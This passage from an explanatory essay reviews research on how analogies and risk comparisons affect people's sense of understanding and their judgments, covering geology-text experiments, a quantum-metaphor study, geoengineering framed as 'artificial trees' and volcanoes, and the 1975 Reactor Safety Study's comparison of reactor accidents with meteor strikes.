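In the second experiment, 54 other students read six textbook passages of about 1,000 words each, with the same statements in place. Half read versions with the analogies, around six per passage. After each passage, students predicted how many of five test questions they would get right, and at the end they took all the tests. The questions required inferences about the geology and never mentioned the analogies.

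This time the analogies did not raise predictions or scores. Both groups were overconfident, expecting on average to get 1.19 more questions right out of five than they did, an overestimate of 24 percentage points. On two of the six topics, weathering and the uplift of mountains, students who had read the analogies scored lower. Chance could plausibly produce differences of that size on two topics, particularly since the overall analysis found no sign that the effect of analogies varied by topic. Students who read the weathering passage with analogies were also more overconfident, overestimating their score by a whole question, compared with about a quarter of a question for those who read it without analogies.

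The 24-point gap also casts doubt on how psychologists have interpreted the older experiments on zippers. After Rozenblit and Keil's participants read an expert's explanation, their ratings of their own understanding rose again, sometimes above their starting level. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that people had read and understood the explanation. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the illusion had returned, since readers of expert explanations generally understand less than they think.

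### Analogies without a mapping

None of the analogies in these experiments came with an explicit mapping between source and target, which is also typical of textbooks. Griffin and colleagues cite a count by Poe and others, who found 874 analogies in seven widely used textbooks and online courses, 81% of them with no mapping.

*Getting the Most out of Analogies in the Geoscience Classroom* (LaDue and Rhoades, 2026) gives examples of both kinds. One textbook describes the light crust of a continent as a life preserver that keeps it afloat, without explaining the comparison further. Another explains that a medical CT scan sends X-rays through a body at many angles to build an image, and that geologists do the same to the Earth with waves from thousands of earthquakes. The second textbook makes clear what corresponds to the X-rays and the body, and why the angles matter.

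Later studies from the same group differ on how much harm unmapped analogies do. An April 2026 conference poster, *Understanding the Effects of Simple Analogies on Comprehension and Metacomprehension in Geoscience*, reported that undergraduates in an introductory geoscience lab who read texts with simple analogies understood less and judged their own understanding less accurately. *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*, by Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, instead reports that simple analogies left understanding unchanged but inflated people's judgments of it. The 2025 experiment with full passages had found no general effect on either. None of the three found that simple analogies improved understanding of geology.

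Elaborated analogies did better. In the simple version of one, a continental glacier spreads outward like honey poured on a plate. The elaborated version also explains that honey is too weak to hold the shape of a column, so it flows sideways from where it lands. Wiley and colleagues report that elaboration accompanied by images improved both readers' understanding and their ability to judge it. LaDue and Rhoades summarize a related experiment in which richer analogies improved understanding but images added no benefit, so the images may not be what helped.

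LaDue and Rhoades also report that simple analogies raise novices' judgments even when the analogies make no sense. If this is right, seeing something familiar on the page is enough to make readers feel that they understand the target, even if they draw no inference from the source.

### Who was misled

*Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension* (Jaeger and Wiley, 2015) reports the best-known result on this subject. Students read about the greenhouse effect, and some also read a comparison to a car parked in the sun. Nearly all of them were overconfident about how well they understood the text, and those who read the comparison were more overconfident than the rest.

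The car analogy made students more overconfident mostly by lowering their scores. Overconfidence is a student's judgment of their own understanding minus their score, and Griffin and colleagues point out that judgments did not rise in general, though the title suggests they did. The analogy seems to have damaged students' understanding without their noticing, which is at least as bad for an overseer as gaining unearned confidence.

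Wiley and colleagues then asked which readers are misled. In their first experiment, 83 students read five science texts of about 550 words each. Half read versions with about 188 extra words of analogy, comparing, for example, the eye to a camera or blood circulation to a city's plumbing. After each text, students predicted their score on a five-question test. At the end, they described what they had based their predictions on.

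About 60% had relied on surface impressions, such as whether the text was interesting or they thought they would remember it. The others had checked whether they understood the mechanism, for instance by trying to explain the main ideas to themselves. The second experiment, with 98 students, changed some of the topics and included the analogies in the explanations. The table shows the average within-person correlation between predictions and scores.

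| | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, surface impressions | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| First experiment, grasp of the mechanism | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment, surface impressions | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Second experiment, grasp of the mechanism | 0.21 | 0.35 |

When students read texts without analogies, how they judged their own understanding hardly mattered. When the texts included analogies, students who relied on surface impressions tended to do worst on the topics they thought they had understood best. This happened in the second experiment even though the analogies had raised test scores from about 2.2 to 2.6 out of five. An analogy can therefore help people learn more while making them worse at judging which parts they have understood.

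The analogies did not raise students' predictions overall, so students weren't simply assuming that analogies help. Wiley and colleagues think the effect varied from text to text. A student who knows cameras well may feel sure of the text on vision, and one who has never thought about plumbing may feel unsure of the text on blood, regardless of how much either has learned. They also suggest that some readers were judging how well they understood the source of the analogy, so a reader who knows why a parked car gets hot might mistake that for knowing why the planet does.

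Students in these two experiments chose how to judge themselves, so some other trait might explain the pattern. A third experiment therefore assigned the method at random to 100 students, all of whom read texts with analogies. Half were prompted to consider whether the text was easy, interesting, familiar or memorable. The other half were told to expect questions about how and why things happen, and to ask themselves whether they could answer such questions or explain the process to a friend. The average correlation was 0.06 in the first group and 0.34 in the second.

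This is the most useful finding for anyone who has to rely on an analogy, but it has weaknesses. Two other ways of computing the correlation showed no clear difference between the groups. Also, no group read texts without analogies, so the prompt may improve self-judgment in general rather than protect against analogies in particular.

The result seems to clash with Sieck and colleagues' finding that writing out reasons did not help people judge analogies, but the tasks differed. Sieck's students could justify a match between two stories by listing similarities. A person who tries to explain how digestion works soon reaches a step he can't supply, and listing similarities won't keep him from noticing.

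### A coin spinning in the air

Meinsma, Reijnierse and Cramer (2026), in *Like a coin spinning in the air*, tested analogies for a technology that almost nobody understands. They recruited 1,167 adults who closely matched the Dutch population in age, sex and education. Everyone read a short news article about plans to build a new quantum computer in the Netherlands. Two-thirds also read a 73-to-80-word paragraph that explained one of two phenomena, either literally or through a metaphor, a term the researchers use to include analogies.

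The two phenomena were superposition, in which a particle is in two states at once until somebody measures it, and entanglement, in which measuring one particle affects another, however far apart they are. The researchers had ChatGPT write five metaphors for each and asked 22 experts to rate them. The experts rated a coin spinning in the air highest for superposition and a pair of dice highest for entanglement. The coin averaged only 4.13 out of 7 for accuracy and validity, though this was higher than the 3.21 for Schrödinger's cat.

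Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they had understood the article. They also described the phenomenon in their own words, and the researchers scored these answers from 0 to 4.

| | Felt understanding of the article (1–7) | Actual understanding of the phenomenon (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.58 | 0.19 |
| Literal explanation | 4.26 | 0.62 |
| Metaphorical explanation | 4.29 | 0.49 |

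Both the metaphor and the literal text taught people something but left them feeling that they understood less. The metaphor did no better than the literal text on either measure. The literal group scored slightly higher on actual understanding, but that could be due to chance.

The two columns measure different things, since people rated their understanding of the whole article but were tested on one phenomenon, so the results don't establish that the explanations cured people of an illusion. Someone who read only that Europe would put a quantum computer in the Netherlands, and felt he understood this, was probably right. The explanations also made the article almost 50% longer and introduced its hardest idea, so people may have accurately reported that they had read something more difficult.

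This was also a poor test of what a good analogy can do. Even the better-informed groups scored well under one point out of four, and only about 13% of those who had read a metaphor used it in their answers. A coin is never heads and tails at the same time, so it lacks the property the metaphor is supposed to convey, whereas the bathtub analogy relies on something true of tubs. A reader who reasons carefully from the coin will conclude that the particle is in one state or the other and we just can't see which. Meinsma and colleagues concede that these metaphors are flawed. One of the experts wrote to them afterward that using a metaphor for such a profound phenomenon was dangerous.

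An overseer may not need to understand superposition. Meinsma and colleagues cite De Jong's argument that experts should tell the public what quantum technology can do and leave out the physics. A legislator deciding who should have access to a quantum computer would probably learn more from a list of its uses than from any explanation of particles. The risk, which Silk-Eglit and Kurtz identified, is that people who know what a thing does believe they know how it works, and then feel qualified to judge how it might fail.

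People who felt they had understood the article also tended to be more favorable toward quantum technology, and this feeling was more strongly linked to approval than actual understanding was. The experiment can't show whether the feeling or the approval came first, since people who like a technology may be more ready to believe they understand it. Average attitudes were about the same in all three groups.

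### Familiar words for the environment

Meinsma and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Reijnierse, Brugman and Droog, in which metaphors did make readers feel they understood more. 510 British adults read an encyclopedia-style entry of about 220 words on the greenhouse effect, the carbon footprint or greenwashing (advertising that makes a company look greener than it is). Each entry had three versions. One was literal, one developed the metaphor in the topic's name, so that the entry on the greenhouse effect described a garden greenhouse, and one switched between unrelated metaphors, such as a blanket and an orchestra.

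Readers of the single, consistent metaphor rated their understanding at 5.44 out of 7, compared with 5.02 for the literal text and 5.18 for the mixed images. On five fill-in-the-blank questions, they averaged 3.08 correct answers, compared with 3.30 for the literal text and 3.05 for the mixed images. Chance could explain these differences in scores, but they are no evidence that the metaphors taught people anything extra. Readers' ratings of their own understanding also did not predict their scores.

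All three versions were the same length and contained the same information, so this is the best-controlled comparison between an analogy and a literal explanation in this group of studies. Its main weaknesses are that many participants already knew a good deal about the environment and that the questions were fairly shallow. Metaphors might help more with beginners or on a test of deeper reasoning.

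### Why the results differ

The next table compares readers of analogies with readers of text without them. For the quantum article, the comparison group read the literal explanation.

| Material | When people rated themselves | Felt understanding | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single geology statements | Before reading the text | Higher | No test |
| Geology passages, about 1,000 words | After reading | Same | Same overall |
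| Science texts, analogy in a block | After reading | Same | Same |
| Science texts, analogy woven in | After reading | Same | Higher |
| Environmental entries, 220 words | After reading | Higher | No clear difference |
| Quantum news article, about 240 words | After reading | Same | No clear difference |

When readers gave their ratings probably explains the most. Someone who has read only one sentence about magma and salad dressing has little to judge except the analogy. After a thousand words, the same reader has struggled with a dozen other ideas, and the analogies are a small part of what there is to judge. The environmental entries also fit this explanation, because they were short and the metaphor filled about half of each one.

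Text length may also have masked an effect of the analogies. People rated longer geology passages lower, and adding an analogy makes a text longer, so the added words could have lowered confidence about as much as the familiar objects raised it. The environmental entries were all equally long, so only the increase would have appeared there. But length can't explain all the results. Analogies also lengthened the single geology statements and still raised their ratings. The two quantum explanations were equally long, so length couldn't have masked a difference between them, yet they produced the same ratings, perhaps because the coin and the dice didn't make anything feel familiar.

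Spelling out the mapping seems to affect what people learn more than what they feel. Scores rose when Wiley and colleagues integrated the analogies throughout the explanation, and they also rose with the richer geology analogies. But Wiley's team had also dropped a text on the atom, whose solar-system analogy had not helped, and added a practice test for everyone, so integrating the analogies may not explain the whole increase in their study. The consistent environmental metaphors did not raise scores, even though their mappings were detailed.

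The effect of an analogy also depends on the reader. Wiley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a text on El Niño. Students weak at spatial reasoning understood it better with an analogy woven through it, while those strong at spatial reasoning did better without one. An average over both groups could show no effect even though the analogy had changed what nearly everyone learned.

In most of these studies, as in the bathtub experiments, researchers added an analogy to a literal explanation, so the extra words alone might account for any rise in scores. Researchers replaced literal text with an analogy of about the same length only in the environmental and quantum experiments, and people did not learn more from the analogy in either one.

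An official at a hearing often gets a one-line comparison and no further explanation. The closest match is the experiments with single geology statements, where analogies raised confidence most reliably but nobody tested what people knew. A researcher could give people one sentence about a technology, with an analogy, a literal addition of the same length, or neither, then ask how well they understand it and test them on that exact point. Half of each group could first try to explain how the technology works without mentioning what it was compared to. If they resemble the students in Wiley's third experiment, those people would have a better idea of which questions to ask an expert.

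## Geoengineering described as artificial trees and volcanoes

An analogy can change whether people approve of a technology without teaching them how it works. Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming, is a good test case because few people have made up their minds about it.

Two geoengineering proposals are commonly compared to things in nature. Scientists and journalists often call direct air capture machines artificial trees. These machines use chemicals to take carbon dioxide out of the air, and the operators then store it underground. Supporters of stratospheric aerosol injection say it would work like a volcano. Aircraft or balloons would release tiny particles, usually sulfur compounds, more than 10 kilometers up to reflect a little sunlight back into space. In the bathtub analogy, air capture adds a drain, while aerosols only mask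 the warming without changing the water level.

Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Like artificial trees?*, report that both comparisons were used in "Experiment Earth?", a series of public discussion groups in 2010. The people running the groups repeatedly called air capture machines "artificial trees" and told participants that releasing sulfur was "no different to a volcano". Support for air capture rose during the discussions, and aerosols were among the more popular ways of reflecting sunlight. The wording may have contributed to this support, which an official could easily have taken for the public's considered view.

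### What the tree and the volcano leave out

The tree comparison helps explain that a machine can take carbon dioxide out of ordinary air, far from any chimney. But unlike a tree, which runs on sunlight and keeps the carbon in its wood, a machine needs a power supply and somewhere to store the gas.

The power supply matters because only about one in 2,300 molecules in the air is carbon dioxide. Separating a small amount of it takes at least W = RT ln(1/x) of energy per mole, where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and x is the fraction of carbon dioxide in the air. At room temperature, this is about 120 kilowatt-hours per metric ton. In 2025, emissions exceeded natural uptake by about 18 billion tons of carbon dioxide (4.9 billion tons of carbon). Removing that much every year would take at least 7% of the world's electricity, and real machines need many times the minimum.

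The comparison also leaves out an advantage of the machine. A tree releases its carbon when it burns or rots, whereas a well-chosen underground store could hold carbon dioxide for far longer. But someone has to check the store for leaks, and the comparison with trees wouldn't prompt a listener to ask who will do it.

The volcano is a better comparison because it is also evidence that particles in the atmosphere can cool the planet. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius, and such observations inspired the proposal. But an eruption adds particles only once. They fall out within a year or two, and temperatures return to where they would have been. An aerosol program would have to keep replacing its particles for as long as greenhouse gases stayed high.

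Suppose greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 0.2°C per decade, and an aerosol program cancels all of that warming for fifty years. If a war or a change of government then grounds the aircraft, the particles soon disappear, and most of the 1°C the program had prevented arrives within a decade or two. Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023), in *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, list this danger, known as termination shock, among the concerns about the technology. The end of a volcano's cooling is harmless, so someone who reasons from volcanoes will probably find it reassuring that the effect is temporary, even though this is one of the main dangers of an aerosol program.

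Nobody decides to have an eruption, either, so someone who pictures geoengineering as a volcano has little reason to ask who would set the temperature or compensate farmers if the rains failed.

### Professor North's two descriptions

Corner and Pidgeon recruited 412 people in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2013, with quotas to match the population. About a quarter had heard the word "geoengineering", and fewer than 2% said they knew a fair amount about it. Everyone read a factsheet of just over 200 words, which warned that geoengineering probably had serious risks and side effects, such as changes in rainfall. The factsheet ended with one of two versions of a quotation from a fictional expert, Professor North. The table shows where the versions differed.

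| | Natural version | Standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Air capture | "acts like an artificial tree by breathing in carbon dioxide" | "involves a chemical process and large industrial machinery" |
| Releasing particles | "imitate the effect of a volcano" | "inject" particles "(also called aerosols)" |
| Why it cools | "When a volcano erupts, there is a temporary cooling effect" because particles such as sulfur reflect sunlight | Chemicals such as sulfur reflect sunlight, and hydrogen sulfide would act similarly |

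Both versions mentioned underground storage and ended with the same sentence about cooling the Earth. Participants then rated, on five-point scales, how much they supported geoengineering, whether it would help the planet more than hurt it, and whether its risks outweighed its benefits. They also answered three questions about how geoengineering related to nature.

Readers of the natural version were slightly more favorable on all six questions. Corner and Pidgeon found no significant difference when they tested the three general questions together, but the difference in support, their main measure, was significant. The standardized effect was 0.10, which here equals the correlation between reading the natural version and supporting geoengineering, so the wording explained about 1% of the variation in support. If the two groups were equal in size and half of all readers approved, a correlation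 of 0.10 would correspond to a 10-point gap in approval, with 55% approving with the analogies and 45% without.

Some of that small effect may come from other differences between the two passages. Corner and Pidgeon say they changed fewer than a dozen words, but the passages differ by around thirty, and the standard version isn't neutral. It mentions heavy machinery and hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas, and Corner and Pidgeon concede that "injection" has medical overtones. This wording may have lowered support, even if the analogies didn't raise it. The natural version also included a fact missing from the standard one, that volcanoes cool the planet, and this is a sound reason to become more favorable.

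People's beliefs about nature predicted their support for geoengineering far better than the wording did. Together, the wording, demographics, values and doubts about climate change explained about 8% of the variation in support, and adding the three questions about nature raised this to 43%. People who agreed that geoengineering is natural were much more likely to support it. When the analysis included the answers to these questions, the effect of the wording fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with the analogies working by making the technology seem natural.

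However, the 43% is less impressive than it looks. One of the three questions was whether humans should be "manipulating nature in this way", which nearly repeats the question of whether the person supports geoengineering. People may also have called geoengineering natural because they already liked it.

Still, if Corner and Pidgeon are right about how the analogies work, people are transferring the wrong attribute. They seem to favor the machine because trees are natural, but the machine doesn't share that attribute, just as the atom doesn't share the sun's yellow color when the two are compared.

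### The volcano and the leaf tested separately

Corner and Pidgeon asked about geoengineering as a whole, so their experiment can't show which of the two comparisons had the effect. Mahajan, Tingley and Wagner (2018), in *Fast, cheap, and imperfect?*, tested the volcano comparison alone. They surveyed 1,000 Americans shortly before the 2016 presidential election. All read a short, plain description of stratospheric aerosols. One group also read that particles from the Pinatubo eruption had cooled the planet by 0.5°C, and another read that some factories already emit such particles.

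Neither addition significantly changed support for using or researching the technology. If the groups were equal in size, an experiment this large would miss an effect as big as Corner and Pidgeon's about one time in four, so the result doesn't refute theirs. But it isolates the effect of the analogy better, because the volcano group read the neutral text with only one sentence added. Neither team asked readers what would happen if an aerosol program stopped, so we don't know whether the volcano comparison misled anyone about that.

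A 2026 study by Sarah Gonzalez-Coffin, Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found that a comparison with leaves raised support. Nautilus' *How Our Attraction to Natural Fixes Can Stymie Climate Progress* (2026) describes the study's two parts. In the first, 1,000 Americans rated ten ways of tackling climate change, including tree planting, air capture, and solar and nuclear power. Ratings of how natural a method seemed predicted support better than ratings of how risky, beneficial, familiar or frightening it seemed. This held across political parties.

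In the second part, a separate group read about solar power, tree planting, air capture and nuclear power. Some read that air capture resembles plants taking in carbon dioxide through their leaves, while others read about an industrial process with synthetic filters, according to the University of Michigan's *Clearing the air* (2026). Natural wording increased support for all four methods, though less for solar power, perhaps because people already know it well.

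The university's account doesn't mention a neutral wording, so here too the filter wording may have lowered support as much as the leaf wording raised it. The natural wording also made people feel that the technologies were safer, which is more worrying than the higher support, because the fact that leaves absorb carbon dioxide is no evidence of whether an underground store will leak.

Psychologists call this preference naturalness bias, and it also affects judgments outside climate technology. Politis' *People Back Climate Solutions That Feel More Natural, Study Finds* mentions that people often rate organic food as tastier and see medicines with ingredients found in nature as safer. Gonzalez-Coffin says the research doesn't advocate greenwashing, and suggests that communicators emphasize whatever is genuinely natural about a technology. That is hard to do for air capture machines, which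 resemble leaves in little beyond absorbing carbon dioxide. A leaf turns the gas into sugar, while a machine binds it to a chemical and then has to release it.

The tree may be a more persuasive comparison than the volcano, since most people like trees and few would want to live near a volcano. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

### How much metaphors usually persuade

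Corner and Pidgeon's effect is about what earlier research would predict. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, pooled experiments comparing metaphorical messages with literal ones and found an average effect on attitudes of r = 0.07. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found an average of 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.12. On the scale used above, these are gaps of seven and nine percentage points. Effects of that size could decide a close referendum, but most people's opinions would not change.

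The best-known experiments on the subject seemed to show a larger effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus infecting a city or a real wild beast preying on one. People wanted to find the source of the virus and prevent its spread, but to catch the beast and cage or kill it. Other participants then read about rising crime in a city, described as either a virus or a beast. Those who read the virus version were 18% more likely to suggest social reforms, according to Thibodeau and Gehring (2015), in *Comparing Metaphors Reveals their Persuasive Capacity*. The 2011 paper reported that a single metaphor could shift opinion by more than the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

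*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reported four follow-up experiments with an added version that called crime simply a problem. They found no overall effect of the metaphors. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) replied that the scoring was out of date. Participants had chosen among five policies, and both teams had counted neighborhood watch programs as law enforcement. People had rated these programs at 59 in 2011 but 37 in 2014, on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement).

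When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted neighborhood watch as reform, enforcement was about five points more popular among people who had read about a beast, both in Steen's largest experiment and in a new one of their own. Under the old scoring, the combined data showed the opposite. It is reassuring that the new ratings came from separate participants, but it is hard to put much trust in a result that reverses when one answer moves to another category.

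Their next experiment avoided the problem by offering only two policies, more street patrols or better education. Of the people who had read about a beast, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who had read about a virus. That gap of about eight points is close to the averages in the meta-analyses and only just reached statistical significance. Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment differed by 22 points, so the result did not support the earlier comparison with party differences.

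Thibodeau and Gehring tried the method on ten issues and found that switching the metaphor moved preferences by 7.1 points on average. This average ignores the direction of the shifts, and with only about 90 people reading each version, chance alone would produce an average of five or six points. Stronger evidence comes from a second group, who judged which policy fitted which metaphor. Metaphors tended to move opinion more when the fit was better, though the correlation was modest (0.29).

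People may not notice when a metaphor has influenced them. In the 2011 experiments, participants attributed their choices to the crime statistics. In the later experiments, about a third of participants could not recall the metaphor moments after reading it, but it had influenced them as much as it had influenced the others. An official may therefore say sincerely, but wrongly, that a comparison played no part in her decision.

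### When somebody mentions the risks

Officials usually hear from opponents as well as supporters. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2022) tested the effect of hearing both sides in *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering*, using arguments rather than analogies. They gave 1,075 Americans short news articles about research into reflecting sunlight. A positive article said that leading scientists recommended the research and that the technology could be fast, effective and fairly cheap. A negative one called the recommendation controversial and warned of drought, famine and damage to the ozone layer. In a trial run, 102 other people had judged the two messages about equally effective.

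People who read the positive article were no more supportive of the research than people who read only a definition, but they were less anxious about it. The negative article lowered support by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Reading both arguments together still lowered support by 0.60 points, though the negative argument always came last, which may have given it an advantage. Adding a paragraph on the general benefits of scientific research reduced the negative article's effect by more than half.

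Bolsen, Palm and Luke came closer to testing the volcano comparison. Their positive text described stratospheric aerosols as safe, cheap and comparable to natural processes such as volcanoes, and it raised support by just over a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. A negative text lowered support by 1.04 points. Another, which alluded to Hansel and Gretel and described a plan to "hack the planet", lowered it by 1.17. Each text combined several arguments, so the results don't show how much the volcano comparison or the fairy tale contributed.

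Five days later, the positive text no longer raised support, and the plainer negative text no longer lowered it. Only the fairy-tale version still lowered support. A legislator who votes on the day of a hearing may therefore be swayed by a comparison that would hardly have affected her vote a week later.

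## Reactor accidents compared with meteor strikes

Unlike the comparisons of geoengineering with trees and volcanoes, a risk comparison uses numbers. It puts an unfamiliar danger and a familiar one on the same scale, such as the yearly chance of a thousand deaths. This seems harder to abuse, since anyone can see which number is larger. The most famous example comes from nuclear power, to which people now often compare AI.

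The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, estimated the chances and consequences of accidents at American nuclear plants. An earlier government study, in 1957, had covered only the consequences. The audience for WASH-1400 included Congress, which had to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, the law that limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the government recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work. About 60 people spent three years and four million dollars on it.

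### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

No commercial reactor of this kind had melted down, so Rasmussen's team calculated the probability of a meltdown from smaller failures, such as broken pumps and valves, for which they had more data.

The Reactor Safety Study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system that should respond, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failed system and works backward to its possible causes, such as a stuck valve or a maintenance mistake. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event trees.

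Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and emergency cooling fails one time in 100. The core then melts by this route once in 100,000 reactor-years. The team added up all the routes they considered important and estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors they expected the country to have by about 1980, the chance of a core melt was one in 200 each year.

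Multiplying probabilities in this way works only if the failures are independent. If they are, three safety systems that each fail one time in 100 will all fail together one time in a million. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables all three, the true figure is about a hundred times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed that the danger was real. The builders had broken rules that require cables to be kept apart so that one fire can't disable several safety systems.

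The team concluded that most core melts would kill nobody. To estimate the rare disasters, they used 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and number of people nearby.

### One chance in a million

The executive summary set the results beside other disasters. These are some of the yearly chances it listed for the United States:

| | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
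| Airplane crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Fire | 1 in 7 | 1 in 200 |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Meteor strike | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The team also estimated a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for dying in a motor vehicle accident.

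Hardly anyone worries about meteors, so a reader who sees the comparison will readily conclude that reactors aren't worth worrying about either. The team did not draw this conclusion, and wrote that a broader part of society should decide what risk was acceptable. The conclusion depends on more than the two probabilities being equal.

The reactor figures include only people who would die soon after an accident. The team explained in a footnote that they had no figures on delayed deaths from the other disasters. Leaving out delayed deaths changes little for a plane crash, but for a reactor accident it leaves out most of the harm. A later table in the summary describes an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year. It would cause about 170 extra cancers a year at first, and most of the cancers would appear over a few decades, so the total would probably exceed a thousand.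 At the same probability, the team expected fewer than ten prompt deaths.

With 100 reactors, the yearly chance of such an accident is one in 10,000. If cancers are counted, a reactor disaster with more than a thousand victims is therefore about a hundred times as likely as the meteor strike in the table. The team pointed out that the extra cancers would be hard to detect because the 10 million people exposed would get about 17,000 cancers a year anyway, but deaths from the extra cancers still belong in the comparison.

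### What a single number hides

Notes under the summary's graphs give an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities and four for the number of deaths. "One in a million" therefore meant anything from one in 200,000 to one in 5 million. If the true factor were 50, the range would run from one in 20,000 to one in 50 million. A legislator might ignore a one-in-50-million danger and hold hearings about a one-in-20,000 danger, but the comparison with meteors would look the same either way.

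The team's calculation for control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core, shows how a precise number can come from very little knowledge. The team wanted to find the chance that three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts.

- If the rods fail independently, the chance is (10⁻⁴)³ = 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.
- If one in every hundred single failures involves all the rods, the chance is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

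The team took the geometric mean of the two, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The ordinary average would have been about one in 2 million, 500 times higher. Someone who sees only "one in a billion" can't tell that the figure depends on the team's choice of average.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote of this calculation in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*: "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They considered the independent-failure figure absurdly low and irrelevant to the real danger. But the effect on the study's overall results was smaller than this example suggests. A later estimate of the chance of a failed shutdown, which drew on a shutdown system found broken during a test in Germany, was four or five times the study's figure.

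### The Lewis committee's verdict

The commission set up a committee in 1977 after Congressman Morris Udall wrote to express misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary. The physicist Harold Lewis led the committee, whose seven members included both critics and defenders of the study.

The committee found the fault-tree and event-tree method sound and recommended using it more widely. The method was especially good at showing which accidents mattered most. For example, the study had traced the largest share of the meltdown risk in one type of reactor to a valve problem, which those plants had since dealt with. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established.

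The committee was much less happy with the numbers. It could not say whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but it was certain that the team's stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was far too small. It could not offer a better figure. The data were often thin, some of the statistics were wrong, and the team had studied only two reactors in detail before extending the results to 98 others. On the other hand, the team had made too little allowance for operators improvising in an emergency, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done.

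The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, took a more favorable view. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were probably quite pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

Lewis and colleagues also criticized the executive summary as a poor description of the study, written in a "generally soothing tone" for the public rather than for decision-makers. The study team had kept the label "fatalities" on its graphs, although reviewers of the draft had often asked for "early fatalities", which would have warned readers that the graphs left out cancer deaths. The team also did not mark where the curves for other disasters passed from recorded events to extrapolation, as reviewers had asked.

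These omissions mattered because few people could check the summary against the study, which was nearly a foot thick and had no index. Lewis and colleagues thought the comparisons belonged in a separate document. They did not test how readers understood the summary, so their view of its effect is an expert judgment.

### The withdrawal and Three Mile Island

When the study came out, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. On January 18, 1979, the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979).

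The commission told its staff to continue using the method where the data were good enough. Staff who used the study's overall results to compare nuclear power with other dangers now had to state how uncertain those results were and mention how hard it is to trust an estimated probability far lower than experience can confirm.

On March 28, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, little radioactivity escaped, and nobody died at the time.

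The accident was evidence that the study's estimate of how often cores melt was too low, but a single accident can't show by how much. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of American experience with the largest commercial reactors. If a core melts once in 20,000 reactor-years, as the study estimated, the chance of a melt within 300 is 1.5%. At one in 4,000, the upper end of the study's range, the chance is about 7%, and at one in 1,000 it is 26%.

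The Three Mile Island accident did not refute the meteor comparison, which concerned accidents that kill a thousand people. The Reactor Safety Study had predicted that a typical core melt would kill nobody, which is what happened. But the comparison counted only deaths, so it omitted the tens of thousands of frightened people who left their homes and the company's loss of a nearly new reactor.

Using fault trees and event trees, the team had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns, a warning that an official who remembered only the meteor comparison would have missed. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the commission's priorities did not adequately reflect this finding. Fault-tree and event-tree analysis has since become a vital part of reactor regulation, according to a history booklet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

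### Ranking the comparisons

The chemical industry faced a similar problem when its plant managers had to explain emissions to people living nearby. Its trade association commissioned a manual, *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988). One part, *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, ranks comparisons by how acceptable the public should find them.

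| Rank | Compare the risk with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, a safety standard, or another estimate of it | "Our estimate is x, and the government's is y" |
| 2 | The risk of doing nothing, of another solution, or of the same problem elsewhere | Burning waste or burying it |
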